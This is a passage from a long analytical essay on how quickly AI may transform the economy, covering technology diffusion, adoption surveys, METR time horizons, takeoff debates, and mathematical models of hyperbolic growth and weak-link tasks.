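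Daly thinks banks are now doing something similar with loans. Several use AI for parts of the process, from the first review of documents to the final check. This saves time and money but leaves the overall process unchanged, just as putting an electric motor in a steam factory left the rest of the factory unchanged.

The comparison with electricity is much more useful for explaining the delay than for predicting its length. Daly counts from the first AI research in the 1930s to 1950s, and so believes that "we are already well into it". If AI took as long as electricity did from Michael Faraday's experiments to the productivity gains, nearly a century, the gains would come between the 2020s and the 2050s. If we instead treat ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the equivalent of Edison's lighting, and assume the same delay from there, they would come in the 2060s. The delay could also be shorter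 for AI, because it reaches any office with an internet connection, whereas factories had to wait for power lines, and because AI, unlike an electric motor, can help redesign the workplace around itself.

### Rich countries and poor ones

Technologies usually take even longer to cross borders. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies arrived faster. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in when they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

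Early figures on AI are consistent with both findings. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1 per cent in the global South. Both numbers would have been close to zero three years before, so generative AI arrived almost everywhere faster than any technology in Comin and Hobijn's data. But the gap between North and South grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Use depends on more than income, since about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI and only about 28 per cent in the United States. Microsoft extrapolates from its own usage data, adjusted for each country's devices and internet access, so small differences between countries may not be real. It also counts somebody who used AI once the same as somebody who runs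 a business with it.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, in which people decide to use the products. Each has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and they expect the economic and social transformation to take decades.

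Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the view of AI as a separate species with its own future. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI, and they think superintelligence, as usually described, is incoherent. They do not try to describe what follows, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Although they dismiss a fast takeoff, their view is rather close to a gradual singularity, including its prediction horizon.

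By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI changes the world. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many heads of AI companies, and even some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously. People who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study the obstacles.

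Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years however good the drug is. They think the sceptic is right about the trials but should also ask whether testing could be faster, for instance through simulation or regulatory changes. This makes the slow view more plausible but less firm. If people can shorten the delays, the 45-year average describes past institutions, and a country that reformed its drug trials could speed up the effects of AI without better AI.

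### Capability and use in 2026

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. This pace has surprised professional forecasters. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the best estimate had risen from five hours to twelve, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction looked much too conservative.

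The exact numbers are uncertain (the confidence interval around those twelve hours ran from 5.3 to 66), but the trend is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount also doesn't always represent the same progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. The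 recent gains came in the harder range, so this finding is no reason to dismiss them.

But time horizons don't measure usefulness. A company that gives a model a 27-hour job and gets a good result half the time still needs someone who can tell the good results from the bad. Most of the tasks also have checkable answers, and developers can train models for such tasks by rewarding success. METR also tried some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, when Kapoor and colleagues asked agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

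The number of users has grown more slowly than the time horizon. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from more than 800 million in October 2025. That is an increase of about half in eleven months, while a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow about eightfold. User numbers cannot keep doubling for long because there are only about eight billion people, so most later growth in AI use has to come from people doing more with it.

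Surveys appear to disagree widely about how many businesses use AI. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69 per cent of businesses used it, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) uses Census Bureau data to put the figure at about 18 per cent of American firms at the end of 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from who answers and what counts as use. The Census asks about the previous two weeks and covers many very small firms, while a finance director may say yes because one employee has a chatbot subscription.

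Researchers agree more about how deeply firms use AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), based on a survey of American executives. The gains they could measure were smaller than those the executives perceived. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), whose analysis dates mostly from June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They find only small effects on national productivity so far, and think the recent rise in productivity growth began before generative AI had spread. They still expect the eventual effects to be large and lasting. Soto and colleagues found no clear widening of the gap between industries that are more and less exposed to AI, which would be an early sign of a real effect.

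Programming is the main exception to shallow use, so it is the best place to see the effects of deep use. Narayanan points out that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. A year earlier, people had expected this to produce far more new software and make engineers obsolete. Companies do release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off users are. Narayanan expects that in other fields, too, AI will take over the tasks people can specify, while people keep the work in between, which is hard to describe but still has to be done. The evidence from programming covers only about a year, though, and factories had electric motors for decades before they got much out of them.

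Light use of AI is spreading faster than that of earlier technologies. In late 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, a faster start than the personal computer or the internet had made. This was partly because AI ran on computers, phones and networks that people already had. Even in that early comparison, AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer. Outside programming and AI research itself, nobody has yet shown that deep use of AI is spreading faster than deep use of earlier technologies did.

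### What it has done to output

Spending on AI has already affected the economy, but mostly in the way any building boom would. American spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½ per cent of output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to estimate the effect of the spending above its earlier trend. This extra spending had raised output by only about 0.3 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, because about three-quarters of the money went on imports. The boom in share prices, which made people richer and more willing to spend, brought the total effect to about 0.6 per cent.

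Furman left out any gain in productivity, for which the signs are "debatable and not large", but a transformation has to come from productivity. In the illustration of 2030 to 2070, growth rises by a full percentage point in the first decade, which adds more every year than Furman's 0.6 per cent adds in total. Furman's number could easily be somewhat too low. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects, partly because its builders estimated it from calm periods. The world also gained more than this way of counting suggests, since the chips America imports are other countries' output. But even if the estimate were doubled, most Americans could not distinguish AI's effect from an ordinary good year.

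### Could AI clear its own path?

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes judging a takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, rather than by output, which may be the wrong measure. The test is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

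People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve itself for some months while little changes outside the data centres, and then deliver centuries of technology within months, weeks or even days. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, the feedback loop also has to run through chip factories and robots, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are relaxed about AI expect no takeoff, only somewhat faster research. This disagreement is easy to miss now that all three groups talk about human-level AI arriving soon. A gradual transition falls between a slow takeoff and no takeoff. For example, at three years of progress per calendar year, the three decades after 2028 would bring ninety years' worth.

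Cotra's measure has a clear advantage over office surveys, because a laboratory that invented a better battery every month would matter even if few banks had reorganised their lending. But it leaves out what happens after invention. Drivers don't benefit from a better battery until carmakers have retooled their factories, so invention could run at ten times the old pace while ordinary life changed only twice as fast as before.

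People who expect a fast change can reasonably reply that sufficiently capable AI could remove the delays that slowed earlier technologies. It could write the software that connects it to the bank's old records. If that cut the cost of installation from $400,000 to $20,000, the credit union would break even after 500 applications, or six months, instead of ten years. AI could also train the staff. If an old bank refused to change, two founders and a few thousand AI agents could start a new one and take its customers. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes the resulting belief that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, even though electricity and the internet took decades. Williams doubts that timetable, but grants that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive and that the best of them dispute only the speed and scale of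 the change.

The reply works better against some obstacles than others. Better AI should shorten delays that come from a shortage of skilled work, such as integration and planning. It helps much less when somebody has the right to refuse. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and the bans on legal advice from AI. Other delays are waiting time, as when a trial to learn whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless a regulator accepts an earlier sign that the drug works. The forty years that factories took is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide for offices, but a better one for hospitals and building sites. If those turn out to be what growth models call weak links, their slowness could hold back the whole economy.

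Another explanation for shallow use lies in the models rather than the organisations using them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models are less productive than they look because they lack basic abilities to learn. A new employee is often not much use in the first week but very useful after six months. If a model cannot improve in this way, a sensible company will give it only small jobs, and reorganising will not help much. On this view, the delay belongs to the first of the four stages, capability, and could end suddenly with a technical advance. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

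New companies offer a way to tell the two explanations apart because they have no old processes to defend. If habit and bureaucracy are the main obstacles, companies founded since 2023 should already be doing the work of much larger competitors in many industries. If they instead hire nearly as many people as older companies did at the same size, the models are probably not capable enough yet. Both explanations are likely to be partly true, so a technical advance could abruptly speed up some industries while bureaucracy still holds back others.

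Much of the public argument about AI leaves out how quickly it will change the world. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complains that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and doubts that this is the right discussion. In Smith's summary of the debate, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each step of AI progress takes more resources than the last, while Patel expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. Even if one of these views is right about AI research, it doesn't settle how long institutions such as hospitals will take to change.

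Important things can still happen while adoption is shallow. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's sea routes, though growth in world output did not speed up much until the nineteenth century. The conquests needed ships, guns and a small number of people willing to use them, but not a reorganised economy. Some uses of AI likewise don't need wide adoption. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. A single government or criminal group with such a system could do enormous damage, even if most businesses had barely started using AI.

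## How can steady growth end in a singularity?

Slow adoption can delay a singularity without ruling one out, because growth that looks steady for decades may already be speeding up. One equation covers most of the possibilities:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the size of something that grows, such as world output or the stock of useful knowledge, and dX/dt is how much it grows in a year. The number g sets the pace at the start, and the exponent φ (the Greek letter phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, gX^(φ − 1). If φ is exactly 1, that rate is always g. This is exponential growth, with the solution X = e^(gt) for a quantity that starts at 1. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as X gets bigger. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as X gets bigger. This is hyperbolic growth, and the solution is

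X = (1 − (φ − 1)gt)^(−1/(φ − 1))

The expression in the outer brackets shrinks to zero when t reaches 1/((φ − 1)g), and at that date X is infinite.

If g is 2 per cent a year and φ is 1.5, X becomes infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years, and the formula simplifies to X = 1/(1 − t/100)². The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15, each about 71 per cent as long as the one before.

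The table compares this path with exponential growth and with logistic growth, which follows dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K) and levels off at a ceiling K. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, as does the adoption of new technologies. In the table, K is 10 and all three paths initially grow at 2 per cent a year.

| Years | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Exponential (φ = 1) | Hyperbolic (φ = 1.5) | Growth rate of the hyperbolic path |
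|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 200% |

After ten years the paths differ by about 1 per cent, less than the likely error in most estimates of world output. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to φ. At the same starting rate, it is 50 years away if φ is 2, 500 years away if φ is 1.1, and 5,000 years away if φ is 1.01. So proving that φ is above 1 would not show that anything unusual will happen this century.

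Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Sandberg gives two examples close to the boundary between this and a singularity. X stays finite on every date if its growth rate is 1 + log X, but reaches infinity in finite time if the rate is 1 + (log X)².

The illustration of 2030 to 2070 roughly follows a hyperbolic path. With φ at 1.5 and growth of 3.9 per cent in 2030, output grows twenty-one-fold by 2070, and growth in each decade is close to that in the illustration. If output continued along the same curve, it would reach infinity in 2081.

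### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for why φ would be above 1 is that many people can use the same idea at once. Somebody has to invent the plough only once, however many farmers use it, so a larger population gets more inventions without each one becoming less useful.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model of most of human history. Output is Y = Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the last, and α is below 1. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α − 1). Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows until income per person falls to a subsistence level, ȳ. Rearranging gives the population that a given technology can support:

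p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1 − α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 per cent more people.

Kremer also assumes that everybody has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate bp, where b is research productivity per person. (A footnote credits Ted Baxter, a sitcom newsreader who planned to have six children in the hope that one would solve the population problem.) Since population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is bp/(1 − α), and therefore

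dp/dt = (b/(1 − α)) × p²

This is the first equation with φ equal to 2. The number of years left until infinity is then one divided by the current growth rate, so a population growing at 2 per cent a year would reach infinity in 50 years.

The historical record fits surprisingly well. In Kremer's data, the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045 per cent a year. In 1960 it had 3 billion, growing by 2 per cent a year. Population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Estimates for prehistory are poor, but no plausible error could make the growth rate constant. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that technology and population had grown faster in those that started with more people.

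The economist Charles Jones objected that a new invention might add a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. Each invention would then raise technology by a smaller percentage than the last. But Kremer showed that population's growth rate would still be proportional to p^α, or about p^(2/3). That makes φ about 1.67, so the model still reaches infinity. Smaller percentage gains from each invention don't prevent the explosion if every gain in output still produces more inventors.

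Population stopped growing hyperbolically because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. According to Sandberg, population has not fitted the curve since about 1970. The predicted date passed last month with a little over eight billion people alive. A later model by Sergey Kapitza removed the infinity by allowing for the limits of human reproduction, and put the fastest population growth at around the year 2000. The hyperbola described thousands of years of history but failed more than half a century before its predicted infinity, because it left out the effect of wealth on birth rates, which had not mattered before.

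### Researchers that money can buy

Falling birth rates broke the link between a richer economy and a larger workforce. AI could restore it, because a rich economy can build more machines even if people have fewer children. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which machines that do all production raise the growth rate, and machines that also do research make growth accelerate.

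The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already worked out a small version of the second case. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts the clock when machines can do computer science as well as people. The combined research community, human and artificial, has size c, which is 1 at the start. One dollar buys an amount x of computing power, also 1 at the start, and R is annual spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the initial price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

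dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the number of researchers grows by however many the money buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff sets the constant of proportionality, A, to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733, so that the human community alone would double the computing power per dollar every four years.

To solve the model, rewrite the second equation as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first, which gives dx/dc = Ac/R. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives Rx = R + A(c² − 1)/2. Putting this back into the first equation leaves

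dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, this is again hyperbolic growth with φ equal to 2. The time to infinity, T, is the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 upwards. With q = 2R/A − 1, the result for positive q is

T = (2/A) × arctan(√q)/√q

For R = 1, q is 10.54 and T is 11.54 × 1.272/3.247, or about 4.5 years. For R = 0.1, q is 0.154 and T is about 11.0 years. For R = 0.01, q is negative, so the formula uses the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, in place of the arctangent. The square root of −q is 0.9405, so T is 11.54 × artanh(0.9405)/0.9405, or about 21.4 years. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, and Sandberg repeats those figures. They are all slightly too long, but the errors don't affect anything important.

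Cutting spending to a hundredth delays the singularity by only 17 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper and even a tiny budget buys more each year. With R at 0.01, the community takes 15 years to double, reaches ten times its original size after a little over 20 years, and becomes infinite about fourteen months later.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would be a thousand times cheaper by 2025. Ten thousand such machines would then cost $100 million, and spending $10 million a year on them would give R = 0.1. If someone had also worked out how to program them, the infinite date would be about 2036. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase in scientific capacity very likely.

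The most doubtful assumption is that twice as many researchers always improve computers twice as fast. Suppose instead that doubling the researchers multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^λ, while each doubling of x divides it by 2^β because further progress is harder. The same steps then make dc/dt proportional to c^((1 + λ)/(1 + β)) once c is large. The community reaches infinity only if λ is greater than β, so that the gain from extra researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty. Solomonoff's version has λ = 1 and β = 0, which are about the most favourable values possible. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the exponent is 0.75, and the community keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.

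A model of this type can also switch from exponential to hyperbolic growth without warning. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) assumes that human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it is as good at the job as they are. AI then takes over the work, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Kendiukhov's illustration measures intelligence by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and starts people a hundred times ahead of machines. Machines catch up after ten years of ordinary exponential growth, and their intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years later. Starting people a thousand times ahead would add only about five years. The size of the gap therefore matters less than the sudden switch, which is the least realistic part of the model. AI takes over some research tasks long before others, as OpenAI's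 figures on its coding agents show, so any change to hyperbolic growth should be visible in advance.

### Separate eras of steady growth

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) instead divides two million years of world output into three eras, each with its own constant growth rate. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry once that era is fully established. This model missed the estimates of past output by an average of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

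Hanson joined one era to the next by combining old output x and new output y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is their ordinary sum. A larger a makes the change sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. The best fit for the arrival of farming was 2.4, a sharp change, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, a very gradual change. The old economy and the new one helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

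The economy grew 246 times as fast in the farming era as in the hunting era, and it grows 144 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. If the next era brought a similar jump, output would double every one to three weeks. In a later version, Hanson gave the doubling time in days. He also simulated such a change, beginning in 2041, with a transition as gradual as the industrial one. In the simulation, the growth rate in 2041 is only 6 per cent higher than before, so 3 per cent growth would become about 3.2 per cent. By 2047 the simulated economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

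If growth follows a hyperbola, the growth rate rises all along, which gives people decades of warning. In Hanson's history, the growth rate can stay flat for centuries and then jump within a few years. This is awkward for the gradual scenario because Hanson is also the economist who gave the best arguments for world-wide development. AI could advance in fifty countries at once and still transform the world economy in six years.

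The estimate in weeks is much less reliable than it looks, because it rests on only three earlier jumps. One of those, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population, is hardly a change of economy. The model also predicts faster growth than the world has had. In the model, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when the growth rate is the average of the two eras' rates, about 5.5 per cent a year. Actual growth has been nearer 3 per cent. Hanson's data, by the economist Brad De Long, add about 0.7 percentage points a year since 1800 for better and more varied goods, which covers less than a third of the gap. Hanson found a similar weakness when he refitted the model to data up to 1900. The refitted model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold.

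### Testing for acceleration

A simple hyperbola does not account for plagues, wars or luck. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) adds random shocks, so that each year's growth rate depends on chance, the size of the economy and a constant rate of decay. A shock changes the size of the economy and therefore later growth, so one epidemic could delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

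Fitting the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 gives a φ of 1.55, close to the value in the worked example. In half of the simulated futures, output reaches infinity by 2047. In the model, the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure is better evidence of the model's rigidity than of what will happen. Raising or lowering the estimates of ancient output by as much as their uncertainty allows moves the median date only to 2043 or 2050.

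The fit is worse for recent decades. In the nineteenth century, growth was faster than the model predicted, but since 1960 it has fallen further and further below the prediction. With a φ of 1.55, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by almost half. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but growth did not speed up. When Roodman used De Long's data up to 2000, the median predicted date for infinite output was 2022. The same method works badly for income per person, which becomes infinite by 6600 BC in the typical simulation starting from 10,000 BC.

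Roodman's best argument is that steady growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. If the growth of population, machines and knowledge all depends on economic output, constant growth requires φ to be exactly 1, and nobody has a good reason why it should be. In most economic models, population, technology or something else grows steadily for reasons outside the model, which avoids the problem. Yet American income per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 to 0.7 per cent. These two centuries of steady growth could be a long pause in the acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

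Recent evidence on productivity favours a slowdown. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity, across countries and periods, rises by roughly equal amounts rather than equal percentages. In the first equation, this means a φ of 0 and a growth rate that slowly falls. This does not contradict Roodman's estimate for the very long run, because inventions of constant size can still lead to an explosion, as in Kremer's model, if more output brings more inventors. In rich countries, it no longer does. The measurements therefore describe an economy in which people do the research, and are only weak evidence about one that can manufacture its researchers.

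In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of a change that would appear before growth took off. He notes that cheaper computing does not necessarily affect total growth. In a 2017 version of the paper, he calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014, while the economy grew at its usual pace. People still need physical goods such as food, so growth explodes only if information can replace labour and materials easily enough. In one simulation, described in *Failed Singularity Model*, capital improves by a constant 10 per cent a year and can replace labour fairly easily. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because the fast-improving part becomes a larger share of the economy.

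If that were happening, productivity growth should be rising, and so should the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and the share of capital that consists of computers and software. Nordhaus listed six such signs, and the data on four of them were evidence against an approaching singularity. So were American spending patterns since 1929 across 89 kinds of goods and services, because people tended to spend a smaller share of their money on things that became cheaper. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

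These tests used data from before generative AI, but others have kept them up to date. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, covers twelve indicators, including three of the original six. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. They are weaker evidence than that rating suggests, because both had been rising long before ChatGPT and the lab's method counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Growth in output and in both measures of productivity was neutral. Economists who take an explosion seriously don't fully agree on what its beginning would look like. The lab dropped one of Nordhaus's signs, a rising ratio of capital to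 output, because self-reproducing machines might eventually push that ratio down.

Other forecasters expect AI itself to level off. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) added together several S-curves, one for each wave of AI research. They fitted the total to the number of well-known AI systems built since 1950 and checked it against counts of research papers. They estimate that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024, and expect it to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless somebody makes a fundamental breakthrough. But every S-curve levels off by construction and, as with adoption, the early figures don't show where. Their AI data also end in 2023, and they count systems and papers rather than measuring what AI can do. The rapid doubling of METR's time horizons in 2026 does not look like a wave past its fastest point. The forecast is weaker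 still because a breakthrough could always start another S-curve on top of the last.

### Where the equations stop

Two economists quoted by Sandberg accepted only models of knowledge that neither reach infinity in the future nor start from zero at some date in the past, which leaves only exponential growth. But a model that reaches infinity can still be useful within its limits. Engineers use Newton's theory of gravity to launch satellites, even though it produces infinities when the distance between two masses shrinks to zero.

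The practical problem is finding where a model stops being useful, and Roodman names three things his own model leaves out. Reinvestment takes time, which hardly matters when output grows by 1 per cent a year but matters a great deal at 1 per cent an hour. People decide how much to consume and invest, and would surely decide differently in an economy that doubled every month. Production also needs energy, and the sun and the Earth's interior supply only a limited amount.

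If new factories take a year to build, the first of these makes the equation doubtful once output doubles in less than a year. In the worked example, that happens around year 97, when X is about 860. The infinity three years later is therefore meaningless, though most of the 860-fold growth before it remains meaningful. This path would also count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from year 86 to year 90, well before the first one-year doubling begins.

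An economy that leaves the curve could also collapse instead of settling into fast, steady growth. Roodman ran a version of the model in which natural resources recover slowly and production uses them up. For most of the simulation, the recovering resources bring the explosion closer. Then output shoots upwards, exhausts the resources and falls to zero. Roodman hopes this is unrealistic, because people would see the shortage coming and change what they do.

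## How long can the tasks machines cannot do hold growth back?

Equations with a single quantity X don't distinguish between the many tasks in an economy, which machines take over at different times. A hospital with perfect diagnostic software still needs somebody to take blood from a frightened child. Such a task is a weak link if output is impossible without it, so that slow progress on it limits total output. In 2026 two groups of economists published models of AI and growth that allow for weak links. In one group's more cautious simulation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. The other group's simulation reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The two models share enough theory that we can identify where they differ.

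### Output as a list of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira treated production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. In the simplest version, every task matters equally and machines do a share β of them. Leaving out a constant, output is

Y = A × K^β × L^(1 − β)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. If capital grows in step with output, output per worker grows at g/(1 − β), where g is the growth rate of A. With g at 1 per cent, automating a third of the tasks gives growth of 1.5 per cent, automating half gives 2 per cent, and automating 90 per cent gives 10 per cent. The owners of capital receive a share β of all income.

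History does not fit this well. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, engines and computers. Capital's share of business income rose only from 35 per cent in 1950 to 42 per cent in 2023, despite seven decades of automation.

In a 2019 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones kept Zeira's list of tasks but changed how the tasks combine. This depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. In Zeira's formula σ is 1, so enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of any one task limits output, however much of the others gets done.

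Suppose a restaurant depends equally on cooking and serving, each at 100, so that output is also 100. If σ is 0.5, making cooking ten times as productive raises output to 182. Making it infinitely productive raises output only to 200, because the waiters are no faster than before. If σ is 1, the tenfold improvement raises output to 316, and infinitely productive cooking makes output infinite.

When σ is below 1, a task takes up a smaller share of spending as it becomes cheaper. Better machines therefore lower capital's share of income, while automating new tasks raises it. The two effects can roughly cancel, which would explain why growth and capital's share are both close to where they began after a century of automation.

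### What perfect automation is worth

The same model gives the value of doing some tasks perfectly. Let P be the output of the tasks that AI will perfect and U the output of all the others, with a and b for the importance of each group. Writing m for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below 1, total output follows

Y^(−m) = aP^(−m) + bU^(−m)

In a competitive market, the first group's share of total cost is s = aP^(−m)/Y^(−m). The second group's share is what remains, so bU^(−m) = (1 − s)Y^(−m). If AI makes P infinite, P^(−m) falls to zero and only the second term is left. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′^(−m) = (1 − s)Y^(−m), and

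Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to two cases. The first is software, which is about 2 per cent of American output. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is 1, so infinitely good software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent. The second is all work that could be done remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of output. With σ at 0.3, perfecting that work would multiply output by 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of 19 per cent (they print 18). The table shows the multiples for other values.

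| Cost share of the perfected tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One-third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The choice of σ matters at least as much as the amount of automation. Conversable Economist reports a calculation by Charles Jones in which output rises by 19 per cent when AI replaces half of all inputs. That figure matches the entry for σ = 0.2.

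Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence for a low σ. First, studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These are upper limits for σ, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. Second, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose to about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though a chip now holds some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other things, its falling price should have led people to spend a larger share of their money on it.

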